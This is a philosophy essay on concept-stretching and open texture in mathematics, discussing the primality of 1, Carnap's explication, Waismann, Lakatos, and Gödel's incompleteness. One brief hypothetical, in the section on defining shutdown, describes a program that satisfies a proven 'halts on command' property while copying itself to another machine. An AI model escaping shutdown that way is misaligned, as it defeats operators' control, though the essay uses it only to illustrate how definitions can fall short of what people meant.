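# Concept-Stretching in Mathematics and Whether Formal Definitions Escape Open Texture

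## What a formal definition is and why one might be revised

Concept-stretching is the widening of a concept to include an object that nobody had in mind when the concept came into use. The name comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who found the practice in the history of mathematics, where a new object can fall under an old term and refute a theorem about it. A related idea is open texture, from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A concept has open texture if a case could arise for which neither its established use nor the facts decide whether it applies. Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were free of open texture, which sounds plausible because mathematicians can define their terms formally, in a language with fixed symbols and rules of inference. Mathematicians do change their definitions, though, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with having made a mistake.

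### The number 1

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that no whole number divides except 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. The words "greater than 1" exclude 1, which would otherwise qualify. The usual reason for excluding it is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, by which every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, ignoring the order of the factors. For example, 6 is 2 × 3. If 1 were prime, 6 would also be 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and infinitely many other products of primes.

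Caldwell and Xiong (2012), in *What is the smallest prime?*, reviewed the historical record and found no period in which most mathematicians considered 1 prime, although it is often said that 1 "used to be prime". For a long time the question could not arise. Euclid defined a number as a multitude composed of units, so the unit itself was not a number. Caldwell, Reddick and colleagues (2012) note in *The History of the Primality of One* that most early Greeks considered it the origin of number. Some later authors, including Nicomachus and Boethius, began the primes at 3 because they considered primes a kind of odd number.

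This changed after 1585, when the Flemish mathematician Simon Stevin showed how to calculate with decimals, treating 1 like any other number. Mathematicians then disagreed for three centuries about whether 1 was prime. Goldbach, Lambert, Weierstrass and Cayley listed it among the primes in at least some of their writings, while Mersenne, Euler and Dirichlet left it out. V. A. Lebesgue left it out in 1856, included it in 1859 and left it out again in 1864. The list of primes in G. H. Hardy's textbook *A Course of Pure Mathematics* started with 1 in the first six editions, up to 1933, and with 2 from the seventh. Hardy and his editors missed another passage, about a decimal whose nth digit is 1 when n is prime, which still treats 1 as a prime in the 2008 printing.

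None of these people had made an error that a proof could expose. Caldwell and Xiong insist that whether 1 is prime is a matter of choice, guided by context and tradition. They also show that the usual reason for excluding it is weaker than it looks, because someone who counts 1 as a prime can save the fundamental theorem by adding "1 <" to it, which restricts it to factorizations into primes greater than 1. D. N. Lehmer kept 1 in the large table of primes he published in 1914. He pointed out that 2 is also an exception to many theorems, yet nobody proposes to exclude it from the primes.

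The decisive reason to exclude 1 from the primes came from other number systems. In the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i² = −1, four numbers divide 1: 1, −1, i and −i. Mathematicians call such numbers units. The Gaussian integers have no usable order from smaller to larger, so the repair "1 <" means nothing there. And 5 is both (2 + i)(2 − i) and (1 + 2i)(1 − 2i), two factorizations that mathematicians want to count as the same because they differ only by units. The theorem therefore has to treat units as a separate class, which leaves little reason to count them as primes. The modern definition for ordinary whole numbers follows this wider theory.

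The wider number systems required a second decision, about which of two conditions to call primality. Schlimm (2011), in *Mathematical concepts and investigative practice*, sets out the two conditions, which pick out the same whole numbers above 1. Euclid's condition is, roughly, that x has no divisors but 1 and itself. The other is that whenever x divides a product ab, x divides a or x divides b. Among the numbers m + n√−5, with m and n integers, 2 meets Euclid's condition because its only divisors are 1 and itself (up to sign). But it fails the other condition, because it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and divides neither of those factors. Mathematicians chose the condition about products as the definition of primality, possibly, Schlimm writes, because it explained more, and renamed Euclid's condition "irreducibility". The number 1 also satisfies the condition about products,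 since it divides everything, so mathematicians have to exclude it by a separate clause.

### The vocabulary of proof

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof as a starting point. One of Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic concerns only the number 1, which, as Caldwell remarks in *Why is the number one not prime?*, is the only whole number with its own existence axiom. Another is that every number has a successor, the next number along.

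A formal system consists of symbols, rules for which strings of symbols count as statements, some axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from earlier ones by their shape alone. A very small system could have the axioms "N(1)" and "for every x, if N(x) then N(s(x))", with N read as "is a number" and s as "the successor of". One rule could allow putting a particular term in place of x, and another could allow deriving "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

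A proof in such a system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Here is one, leaving out the second axiom itself: N(1); if N(1) then N(s(1)); therefore N(s(1)). Checking it doesn't require knowing what N means, so a computer can do it.

A model of the axioms is a collection of objects, together with a reading of the symbols, that makes all the axioms true. The whole numbers from 1 upwards are a model of the two axioms above. So are the positive even numbers, if "1" stands for 2 and s for "add two", and so is a single object that is its own successor. Peano's further axioms rule out the single object, but the even numbers still satisfy them.

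The extension of a concept is the collection of things it applies to; the extension of "prime below 10" is 2, 3, 5 and 7. A counterexample is an object for which a general claim fails, as 2 does for "every prime is odd". Whether an object is a counterexample depends on the extensions of the concepts in the claim. For example, 6 is a counterexample to unique factorization only if 1 counts as a prime.

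A proof requires the extensions of its terms to stay fixed. Schlimm illustrates this with Pluto. From "Pluto orbits the sun" and "if Pluto orbits the sun, then Pluto is a planet" it follows that Pluto is a planet. If the extension of "planet" changed between the premises and the conclusion, the premises could be true and the conclusion false, and the rule of inference would be unreliable. In 1903 the logician Gottlob Frege set a stricter requirement, that a definition determine for every object whether it falls under the concept. He added that people may be unable to find out. For example, the definition of "prime" determines whether a billion-digit number is prime, even if nobody ever works out the answer.

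### Explication

Most important definitions begin with a word that people already use with some success but want to make more exact. The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that better serves some stated purpose, and gave his fullest account of it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). One of his examples, which Brun (2015) discusses in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, is "fish". The everyday concept suits a fishmonger and once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that, simplified, amounts to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales.

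Carnap listed four things to look for in the new concept: similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness (it should figure in many laws or theorems) and, when all else is equal, simplicity. The new concept may decide cases that the old one left undecided, and it may also overturn cases that everybody thought clear, as with the whales. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains, no explication of a concept is the correct one. Several may exist side by side for different purposes. The history of 1 is an example. The makers of factor tables were interested in numbers that are not composite, so 1 belongs on the list for their purpose, but not for a theory of factorization.

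An explication does not have to be formal either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a simple example, the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006. Under that definition, a planet is a body that orbits the sun, has enough mass to have pulled itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight bodies meet all three conditions, but Pluto fails the last because it has not cleared its neighbourhood.

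The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace an ordinary concept with an exact one is "to change the subject", and leaves the problem people had with the ordinary concept unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only from the looseness of ordinary words and disappear when the words are made more precise. The strength of the objection seems to depend on who was relying on the old concept. Hardly anyone outside mathematics had a stake in whether 1 was prime. But people do rely on the ordinary meaning of a word like "safe", so a proof about a substitute may not give them what they wanted.

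### Settling cases and being adequate

People can easily confuse whether a definition settles every case with whether it is adequate. A definition is adequate if it captures the informal notion it is meant to formalize.

Lehmer defined a prime as a number that no number divides exactly except itself and 1. His definition counts 1 as prime, and the modern one does not. Both settle the status of every positive whole number, so the reason for preferring one has to come from what people want the concept for, not from its precision. The definition of "planet" has roughly the opposite problem. Most astronomers can live with how it classifies the familiar bodies, but it gives no threshold for "nearly round", and one can imagine a lump of rock over which two competent observers would differ.

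The questions also call for different kinds of evidence. Proof settles whether an object falls under a formal definition, at least when a proof is within reach. Whether the definition is adequate is not a matter for proof, or not entirely, because it depends on a comparison with an informal notion that no formal system contains. One can argue for adequacy, without proving it, by checking familiar cases, by showing that independent attempts to define the notion arrive at the same extension, or by pointing to the theorems that the definition makes possible.

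As the case of 2 shows, a definition that settles every case does so only within some domain, and the domain can grow. Euclid's condition settled every case among the whole numbers, but when mathematicians began to work with numbers of a kind he had never considered, someone had to say what the condition meant for them before it could settle anything there. Schlimm gives two ways to describe what happened. On a view modelled on Frege, each concept is fixed forever, and the word "prime" moved from one concept to another. On a view modelled on Lakatos, there was one concept all along, and it changed. Schlimm thinks a historian could use either.

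### Waismann and Lakatos

Friedrich Waismann (1896–1959), an Austrian philosopher who belonged to the Vienna Circle and later taught at Oxford, introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 paper on verification. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) report in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that he claimed most empirical concepts "are not delimited in all possible directions", however carefully we define them. He made an exception for mathematical concepts, which he called closed. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, thinks this exception is "not quite right", because some mathematical notions had open texture before anyone defined them rigorously.

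Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science at the London School of Economics. His *Proofs and Refutations*, which grew out of his doctoral work, appeared as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976, after his death. It is a dialogue in which a teacher and some unusually able students argue over a formula about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. *Kneebone and Lakatos*, by Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg, summarizes the claim Lakatos is known for, that proofs also shape the concepts in the theorems they establish and that counterexamples prompt mathematicians to change those concepts. One student in the dialogue even denies that exact, inelastic concepts exist.

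### A definition of shutdown

Suppose engineers want to guarantee that a computer system can always be shut down. They formally define this to mean that whenever the operator sends the stop command, the program halts within ten steps. They prove that their program has this property, and the proof is accepted by a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Then somebody notices that the program can start a copy of itself on another machine before it halts.

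The theorem is still true, since the program does halt within ten steps. The engineers could hold that the copy is a different system and leave the definition alone. They could also decide that this is not what they meant by shutting the system down, rewrite the definition to cover copies, and look for a new proof. The practical question is whether they would keep a definition like theirs once the computer had checked the proof, or revise it each time an awkward case turned up.

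## Open texture and how it differs from vagueness

Waismann's 1945 paper, "Verifiability", was his contribution to a symposium on a doctrine of the Vienna Circle. Moritz Schlick, who founded the Circle, sometimes said that the meaning of a sentence is the method of its verification, the way one would check whether it is true. According to the encyclopedia entry *Verifiability Principle*, he meant only that the check had to be logically possible, not that anyone had to be able to carry it out. Waismann had been the first to formulate the principle explicitly, so by 1945 he was arguing against a view he had helped create.

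Waismann was also arguing against a narrower claim, that one can translate statements about material objects, without loss of meaning, into statements about sense experience. "There is a cat next door" would then mean that people would see, hear and feel certain things if they went next door. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, traces the idea of open texture to this dispute. Waismann's German term was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and the logician William Kneale suggested the English term, "open texture".

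### The cat and the gold

Waismann asked how someone could be certain that there is a cat next door. They could go and look, stroke the animal and get it to purr. But suppose it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. People could say that it was a new species, or that it was a cat with extraordinary properties. Waismann thought that their past use of the word "cat" would not settle which to say, because they had only used it for animals that do neither of these things and had never needed a rule for one that did.

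His other main example was gold, which scientists could identify by its spectrum, the pattern of lines in the light it gives off. Waismann imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but also emitted a new kind of radiation. He granted that such things do not happen, but it was enough for his purpose that they might, because open texture concerns the possible cases a concept leaves undecided, however unlikely they are.

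Margalit's *Open Texture* summarizes the argument against the Vienna Circle's doctrine. No set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage them all. So nobody can conclusively verify a sentence that contains such a term. Since these sentences do mean something, conclusive verification cannot be the test of whether a sentence has meaning.

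### From incomplete description to incomplete definition

Waismann also tried to explain why most empirical concepts are open-textured. According to Ogleznev, the explanation is that people cannot conclusively verify a statement because they cannot completely define its terms, and they cannot completely define the terms because they cannot completely describe the things the terms apply to. Waismann illustrated the second step by holding up his right hand. He could state its size, shape, colour and the chemistry of its bones, and there would always be another detail to add. A finished description would contain everything relevant to whether the thing is a hand, so one could turn it into a complete definition. Since nobody can finish the description, a case may always arise that the definition does not cover.

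This step seems too quick. Most further details about a hand don't affect whether it is a hand, so its description can be endless even if the definition is finished. A stone either weighs more than a kilogram or does not, whatever else we discover about it. Ogleznev mentions that Kyle Wallace argued in 1972 that terms of measurement, among others, are empirical and closed. Waismann claimed open texture only for most empirical concepts, but he might not have exempted measurement. Shapiro and Roberts discuss a later paper in which he imagined three rods. Laid side by side, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first is always slightly shorter than the third. People could insist that the first and third are "really" equal and blame some distorting force, but their rule would no longer help them predict any measurement. So even "the same length" depends on rods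 behaving as they always have.

Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, ask why descriptions are incomplete. If the reason is that their words have open texture, the explanation is circular. The paper finds two other explanations in Waismann. The first is that every definition holds only under normal conditions, which nobody can list in full. This is also circular if the list is endless because its own terms have open texture. The second comes from quantum mechanics, in which a particle need not have a definite value for each of its properties at every moment. This is a strong assumption, and it would explain at most the open texture of concepts to which the quantum description is relevant.

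A more modest explanation doesn't require anyone to say what a complete description would be. Shapiro and Roberts observe that people use some words on the assumption that certain things go together or never happen. People assume, for example, that cats stay roughly the same size once grown and do not return from the dead. When such an assumption fails, or somebody imagines it failing, established use doesn't settle whether the word applies. Shapiro and Roberts do not claim that every instance of open texture arises in this way, but the explanation fits the cat example well.

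### Vagueness

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. His examples of vague words were "heap" and "pink", which people use "in a fluctuating way". If someone removes grains from a heap one at a time, at some point people will disagree about whether it is still a heap. People use "gold" consistently, but it still has open texture, because cases that nobody has met could leave them unsure whether the word applies.

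Waismann thought that more accurate rules can cure vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the first claim with "tall". If everyone agrees to call a man tall when his height is at least 1.835 metres, the familiar borderline cases disappear. The rule works because people know in advance that the unclear cases lie on the scale of heights. With open texture, they don't know where unclear cases will arise, so they cannot write a rule to prevent them. Imocrante and Zanetti repeat Fenner Tanswell's example of a person with two heads, one hairy and the other not. Defining "bald" by the number of hairs on a person's head would remove the ordinary borderline cases but would not settle whether this person is bald. Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness".

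His own cases are fantastic, but more realistic ones have since occurred. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother" from the *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and, adoption and the like aside, brought it up, so they hardly ever had to hesitate over the word. Reproductive medicine has made it possible for these to be three different women. Blackburn thought it fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, because the word was never adapted to choosing between them. Shapiro and Roberts say that speakers can instead simply decide, let the word acquire several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture may remain whichever they choose.

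A rule can be both vague and open-textured. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed Waismann's term "open texture" for the law in 1961, and his best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but roller skates, toy trucks and motorized wheelchairs are doubtful. Ogleznev acknowledges that these are known fringe cases, unlike a cat that suddenly grows to nine feet. The officials who wrote the rule could have settled these cases with a list, but the list could not have covered machines that nobody had yet thought of.

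Not every change in a concept fills a gap of this kind. Before 1905, people called two events simultaneous if they happened at the same time, and nobody thought the concept needed further explanation. Einstein showed that events that are simultaneous for one observer may not be for another moving relative to the first. Shapiro and Roberts find this close to open texture but more complicated, because a physical theory drove the change, not the discovery of an unclassified object. The change affected ordinary pairs of distant events, which people had supposed the concept already covered. Waismann doubted that it makes sense to ask whether a word has kept its meaning in such cases, because he considered the expression "has the same meaning" too blurred. This would explain why a historian of "prime" can say either that the word kept its meaning or that it changed.

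### Three definitions of open texture

Philosophers today use "open texture" in different senses. *Open texture, rigor, and proof* (Zayton 2022) compares three definitions.

The first definition is from Shapiro's 2006 book on vagueness. A concept has open texture if and only if there are cases in which a competent, rational speaker may acceptably say either that the concept applies or that it does not. Imocrante and Zanetti explain the idea with Shapiro's example of 2,000 cards in a row, the first clearly green and the last clearly yellow, with no visible difference between neighbours. Speakers may call a card in the middle either colour. But if they call card 1,025 green, they have to call card 1,026 green as well or take back what they said about card 1,025.

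The second definition adds a requirement to the familiar one, on which a concept has open texture if established use and the facts leave undecided whether it applies to some possible object. The second requires that such an object always be possible. Tanswell proposed it in 2018, and Shapiro and Roberts later gave a similar one. Tanswell's version also requires the object to lie outside the concept's standard domain.

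Zayton takes the third from John Horty (2020). Suppose someone applies a concept to an object on the basis of a description. The concept has open texture if and only if, for any such object and description, one could add details that would leave the person no longer entitled to apply the concept on that basis.

"Cat" has open texture under all three definitions, but the animals that give it open texture differ between them. One is a cross between a house cat and a serval, a larger African wild cat. One competent speaker may call it a cat in the everyday sense and another may refuse, without either misusing the word. This is enough for open texture under Shapiro's 2006 definition. Tanswell's definition excludes the cross, because such animals are familiar and lie within the range of things for which people already use the word. Shapiro and Roberts's definition has no clause about a standard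 domain, and whether the cross counts under it depends on whether vagueness is also a matter of undecided use, which they decline to settle. In *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*, Ben-Yami (2015) complained that Shapiro's earlier use of "open texture" hides a separate and important kind of indeterminacy, although Shapiro knew that he was departing from Waismann.

The gigantic cat is the central case for the second definition, since neither use nor facts decide whether it is a cat. It also meets the first if either answer is acceptable, which Shapiro assumed of every unsettled case. An example from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who had similar ideas to Waismann's at about the same time, gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Austin imagined a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. He thought people would not know what to say about it, rather than say they had been wrong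 to call it a goldfinch. If he is right, the second definition covers such a bird but the first may not, because a speaker who confidently gave either answer would be going beyond what the word allows.

Finally, suppose the animal next door looks, moves and purrs like a cat, but someone opens it up and finds motors. Zayton uses such a robot to show how further detail can overturn the application of a concept. The robot is an instance of open texture under Horty's definition, because the description that supported calling it a cat no longer does so. It is not an instance under the other two definitions, because the use of the word and the facts settle that one robot among ordinary cats is not a cat, and that whoever called it one was mistaken.

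Zayton thinks that Horty comes closest to Waismann, whose story is about a single creature that people have already called a cat and then learn more about. But he thinks Horty's definition needs a repair, because "the cat next door" is also a description, and nothing one could add to it would stop the thing from being a cat. He therefore suggests counting only descriptions that give independent reasons for applying the concept. Even with this repair, the definition groups together cases that call for different responses. People who discover the motors would correct a belief and leave the word "cat" as it was, whereas people faced with the giant would have to decide something about the word. The second definition is therefore the most useful for asking whether a definition will need revising.

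The word "always" makes that definition much more demanding. Zayton notes that Tanswell's version originally lacked it and that Vecht added it in 2020. The definition in *Open Texture and Analyticity* also omits it, so one possible undecided object is enough. Under this weaker definition, if size were the only gap in the concept "cat" and zoologists ruled that a cat remains a cat at any size, the concept would have had open texture before the ruling but not afterwards. Under the stronger definition, no ruling could close an open-textured concept, because another undecided object would always be possible. Waismann clearly meant the stronger claim, since he wrote that people can never fill all the gaps. One example is enough to show that a concept has a gap, but showing that the gaps never run out takes a general argument, and Waismann's was the doubtful step from incomplete descriptions to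 incomplete definitions.

### Undecided or merely unknown

Ben-Yami (2025) argues in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* that Waismann took the idea largely from Ludwig Wittgenstein and handled it less precisely. Waismann had access to drafts of the *Philosophical Investigations* before its publication, and Ben-Yami finds that one of Waismann's key examples derives closely from Wittgenstein's work. Imocrante and Zanetti compare Waismann's cat example with section 80 of the *Investigations*, in which a chair disappears when somebody goes to fetch it. Ben-Yami's main criticism is that Waismann does not properly distinguish semantic points, about what the use of a word has determined, from epistemic ones, about what people know.

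In the passage about the cat, Waismann asks whether he can be absolutely certain that his statement was true, which is a question about knowledge. He then asks what he should say if the creature grew to a gigantic size, which is a question about language. The robot and the giant show why the difference matters. Someone who wonders whether the thing next door is a robot can find out by examining it. Someone could know everything about the giant and still not know whether to call it a cat. Waismann often wrote of "doubt", which fits both situations and does not separate them. Wittgenstein was clearer when he denied that people are ignorant of the limits of the word "game": "We don't know the boundaries because none have been drawn."

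Shapiro and Roberts begin to answer this by advising readers not to put too much weight on the language of certainty and verification in Waismann's example, because the idea is that the application of the word is open. One can add that Waismann's opponents were verificationists, who hold that a sentence's meaning is how one would check it. Against them, an unanswered question about what would count as checking is already a question about meaning, so Waismann could pass from one to the other without confusion.

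Waismann also knew that people can fail to verify a statement for reasons unrelated to open texture. His example, as Ogleznev reports, was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Waismann held that the concepts in the conjecture are closed, and that nobody can check every even number because there are infinitely many.

The criticism still seems right about the argument from the incomplete description of a hand. Even a complete description of the gigantic cat would not tell anyone what to call it, because someone would still have to decide how to use the word. So the incompleteness of descriptions cannot be the source of open texture, at least in the sense of the second definition. Horty's definition is built on the same idea about descriptions, which is why it includes the robot. The examples of the cat and the mother need only an assumption behind the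 use of a word and a case in which the assumption fails, so they do not depend on that idea.

Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think people draw boundaries only by giving definitions. The objection may be fair to the 1945 paper, but a few years later Waismann insisted that there are many kinds of definition and that the most interesting concepts, such as truth, time and cause, cannot be explicitly defined.

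A further objection is that open texture is not the possibility of vagueness. Ben-Yami's earlier chapter helps explain this with an example from Wittgenstein. The rules of tennis set no limit on how high a player may throw the ball, whereas a vague limit would clearly allow one metre and clearly forbid a hundred. If height ever became a problem, the players would have to invent a rule rather than make an existing one more exact. Ben-Yami calls a case vague when the use of a concept provides reasons both for and against applying it and neither side is sufficient. By that test, however, "mother" is less clearly different from a vague word than the tennis example is. Existing use gives reasons to apply it to the woman who carried the child and to the woman who provided the egg, and nothing settles the matter. Waismann's phrase "something like possibility of vagueness" describes that situation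 rather well, but it describes the tennis example badly.

Others would accept the distinction between undecided and unknown but classify Waismann's gold case as unknown. On a common view that goes back to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, a word like "gold" picks out a kind that exists in nature, whatever people know about it. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, the number of protons in each atom's nucleus. A sample with Waismann's new radiation would be gold if its atoms had 79 protons, and anyone who hesitated would just not know yet whether it was. Future science would then settle such cases, including ones nobody has imagined.

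Shapiro and Roberts neither endorse nor reject this view, but they point to its limits. It applies only to possible worlds that are enough like the actual one, so a substance that passed every other test for gold but had no atomic nuclei would raise Waismann's question again. It is also unclear what makes a word the name of a natural kind, because classification depends on its purpose, as when cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges. The view also does not help with words for artefacts, such as "vehicle", or with "mother" once three women share what used to be one role, since further research on the women would not reveal that one of them had been the mother all along.

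## Waismann's argument that mathematical concepts are closed

Waismann exempted mathematics because he thought open texture arises when a description can never be finished, as with a cat or a hand. In the 1945 paper he wrote that giving a triangle's three sides describes it completely, because whatever one might add is "included in, or at variance with, the data". Ogleznev quotes a paper from the following year in which Waismann extended the point to all of mathematics, writing that open texture is "absent in logical and mathematical concepts".

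Waismann's premises are that open texture comes from incomplete description and that mathematicians can describe their objects completely. The case of the gigantic cat makes the first premise doubtful, but he could still be right that triangles, unlike cats, have complete descriptions.

### Triangles

In Euclidean geometry, the geometry of flat surfaces, the lengths of a triangle's sides fix its angles. If C is the angle opposite side c, then cos C = (a² + b² − c²) / 2ab. In a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres, the angle opposite the longest side has a cosine of (9 + 16 − 25) / 24 = 0, so it is a right angle. The side lengths therefore already imply that the triangle has a right angle and an area of 6 square centimetres, and they rule out an angle of 100 degrees. By contrast, what people knew about gold neither implied nor excluded the new radiation in the gold example.

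Some additions are like the radiation, though, because the side lengths do not determine where the triangle is or whether someone drew it in chalk. Waismann presumably meant only additions about shape and size, so his description is complete only for questions about those.

The description also assumes a flat surface. On a globe, a route from the north pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and back to the pole has three equal sides and three right angles, whereas a flat triangle with equal sides has angles of 60 degrees. Adding the radius of the globe repairs the description, at least for triangles that are not too large.

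Shapiro raises a harder case, three-sided figures in spaces whose curvature varies from place to place, where it is unclear what counts as a straight line. On a hilly landscape, a path could be straight because it is the shortest route between its ends, or because it never turns left or right. A path over a summit may never turn and still be longer than a path round the side. If hikers join three huts by paths that never turn, and one of the paths is not the shortest, it is unclear whether the figure is a triangle. Mathematicians can define "triangle" for such surfaces, but the word's use in flat geometry doesn't determine how they should do so.

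Shapiro suggests that "Euclidean triangle" is a better candidate for a closed concept, because it is harder to think of cases that would reveal open texture. One awkward case is a figure with sides of 3, 4 and 7, whose corners lie on a single line. Some people count this as a (degenerate) triangle and others do not. But the case is easy to foresee, and one clause in the definition settles it, much as a clause excludes 1 from the primes.

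Other examples of closed concepts have the same form. Shapiro (2017), in *vagueness in mathematics?*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, finds it hard to imagine a borderline case of "even natural number". Zayton reports "prime natural number" as another example. Each phrase names a domain as well as a property, so 2 + i is clearly not a prime natural number, because it is not a natural number. Waismann's example, however, was "triangle" without the adjective, which geometers had no reason to add until they studied triangles on other surfaces.

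### The kinds of number

Waismann knew that mathematical concepts can grow. His *Introduction to Mathematical Thinking* (1936) is about how concepts are formed in modern mathematics, including the other kinds of number that mathematicians built on the natural numbers. Schroeder and Tomany (2019), in *Friedrich Waismann's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describe the book as an account of Wittgenstein's ideas about mathematics. In its sixteenth chapter, Waismann defended Wittgenstein's view that mathematicians invent rather than discover. Zayton adds that Waismann presented himself as an advocate of David Hilbert's axiomatic method, in which the axioms fix the meaning of their terms.

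New kinds of number are usually built from older ones. An integer, for example, can be defined using pairs of natural numbers. The pair (5, 3) represents 5 − 3, and (6, 4) represents the same integer because 5 + 4 = 6 + 3. The integer +2 is then a different object from the natural number 2. Kaufmann (1978), in *Negative numbers, fractions and irrational numbers*, quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that people were slow to find correct definitions because they believed that each extension of number includes the earlier sorts as special cases. If Russell was right, mathematicians defined new concepts without stretching the concept of natural number. This fits Waismann's later claim well, because each concept of number can be closed however many there are.

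The general concept of number fits Waismann's argument less well. When mathematicians invent new number-like objects, they have to decide which to call numbers. In 1843 William Rowan Hamilton introduced quaternions, which have the form a + bi + cj + dk. Four real numbers describe a quaternion completely, but the order of multiplication matters: ij = k, while ji = −k. Someone could know everything about quaternions and still hesitate to call them numbers. So a complete description of an object may not settle whether a given concept applies to it, and Waismann's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise about mathematics alone.

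A position in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* would reconcile the book with the 1945 paper. Wittgenstein compared the kinds of number to the members of a family, who resemble one another without all sharing one feature. He added that people can give "number" rigid limits for some purpose or use it without any. On this view "natural number" is closed and "number" is not. Waismann may well have agreed, but he did not draw this distinction in his claim about mathematical concepts. Ogleznev notes that Waismann spoke mainly about the natural numbers and did not say whether, for example, the concept of an infinite decimal is closed.

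In his Oxford lectures of the 1950s, published posthumously in 1982, Waismann moved further from the idea that mathematics is complete in itself. Schroeder and Tomany report that he now held that axioms limit the meaning of a term like "straight line" without fixing it fully, and that the term gets its full meaning only when someone connects it with something in experience, such as the path of a light ray. By the standards of his 1945 paper, the resulting concept would surely have open texture, since light might behave in unexpected ways.

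He also became more inclined to see mathematicians as discoverers. His example was the endlessness of the number series, which he thought was not an arbitrary convention like a rule in a card game. Schroeder and Tomany reply that people can discover the consequences of rules they invented. A young chess player may discover that a rook can force checkmate and a knight cannot, but this does not show that anyone discovered the rules of chess. The comparison also explains how an invented concept could be closed. Once adopted, the rules determine whether a position is checkmate, even if it has never occurred in a game.

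### Complete description in a formal language

Zayton makes the idea of a complete description exact by restricting it to a formal language, although he does not claim that Waismann had this in mind. A description φ of some objects is complete if, for every formula ψ about those objects in the language, either ψ or its negation can be proved from φ (φ ⊢ ψ or φ ⊢ ¬ψ). This corresponds closely to Waismann's "included in, or at variance with, the data".

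Waismann's triangle passes this test. In 1948 the logician Alfred Tarski published a proof that his axioms for elementary Euclidean geometry settle every statement in their language. The language has variables for points and can express that one point lies between two others, or that two points are as far apart as another two. Suppose φ consists of Tarski's axioms for the plane and the condition that x, y and z are the corners of a triangle with sides in the ratio 3 : 4 : 5. Any two such triangles differ only in position, size and orientation, which the language cannot express, so φ settles every formula about x, y and z. The language also cannot express whether someone drew the triangle in chalk.

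The natural numbers fail this test. Saying that x = 1 + 1 does not completely describe the number 2, because the formula ψ could be "x = 1 + 1, and every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A complete description would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other question that one can state in the language.

Peano's axioms are the natural place to look for such a description. In their first-order version, the variables range only over numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent list of axioms includes a modest amount of arithmetic and could be generated by a computer, it doesn't settle every statement of arithmetic. He gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that "p is the code of a proof of the statement with code n" became a relation between numbers. He then constructed a statement G that is true if and only if no number is the code of a proof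 of G.

Suppose someone could prove G from Peano's axioms. Some number would be the code of that proof. Anyone could verify this by calculation and so prove "not G" as well, and the axioms would be inconsistent. So if the axioms are consistent, G has no proof, which means that G is true. If the axioms are also true of the natural numbers, "not G" has no proof either, because one cannot prove a falsehood from true axioms. Adding G as a new axiom makes G provable, but the same construction then gives another unprovable statement for the longer list.

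Zayton's other test replaces proof with truth. A description φ is complete in this sense if, for every statement ψ, either ψ is true in all models of φ or ¬ψ is (φ ⊨ ψ or φ ⊨ ¬ψ). First-order arithmetic fails this test too. In first-order logic, a statement that is true in all models of the axioms always has a proof, so there must be models in which G is false. These models contain the ordinary numbers and extra objects that come after all of them.

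The second-order version of the axioms excludes such models because it has variables for collections of numbers as well as for numbers. Under its induction axiom, any collection that contains 1 and the successor of each of its members contains every number. The collection of objects reachable from 1 in finitely many steps meets this condition, so it contains every number and there are no extra objects. The first-order version has induction axioms only for collections that a formula in its language defines, and no formula defines this collection in the models with extra objects.

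It follows that all models of the second-order axioms have the same structure, a property logicians call categoricity. We can compare two models by pairing their first objects, then the successors of those objects, and so on. By induction, every object in each model has a partner. A statement of arithmetic that is true in one model is therefore true in all of them, so second-order arithmetic passes the test of truth in all models.

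Second-order arithmetic still fails the test of proof, because Gödel's theorem also applies to any system of rules for second-order logic in which a computer could check the proofs. Either Goldbach's conjecture or its negation follows from the second-order axioms, but there may be no proof of the one that does. Zayton attributes only this failure to Gödel, and attributes the failure of first-order arithmetic to the models with extra objects. This is not quite right, because Gödel's theorem accounts for both failures. Models with extra objects don't explain the first-order failure, since the set of all true first-order statements of arithmetic also has such models and still settles every first-order statement of arithmetic.

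Zayton has reservations about what these results mean for open texture. A description can be complete only relative to a vocabulary. Second-order arithmetic has no symbol for set membership, so it doesn't settle whether 3 is a member of 5. If one builds the numbers out of sets, 3 is a member of 5 in John von Neumann's construction but not in Ernst Zermelo's.

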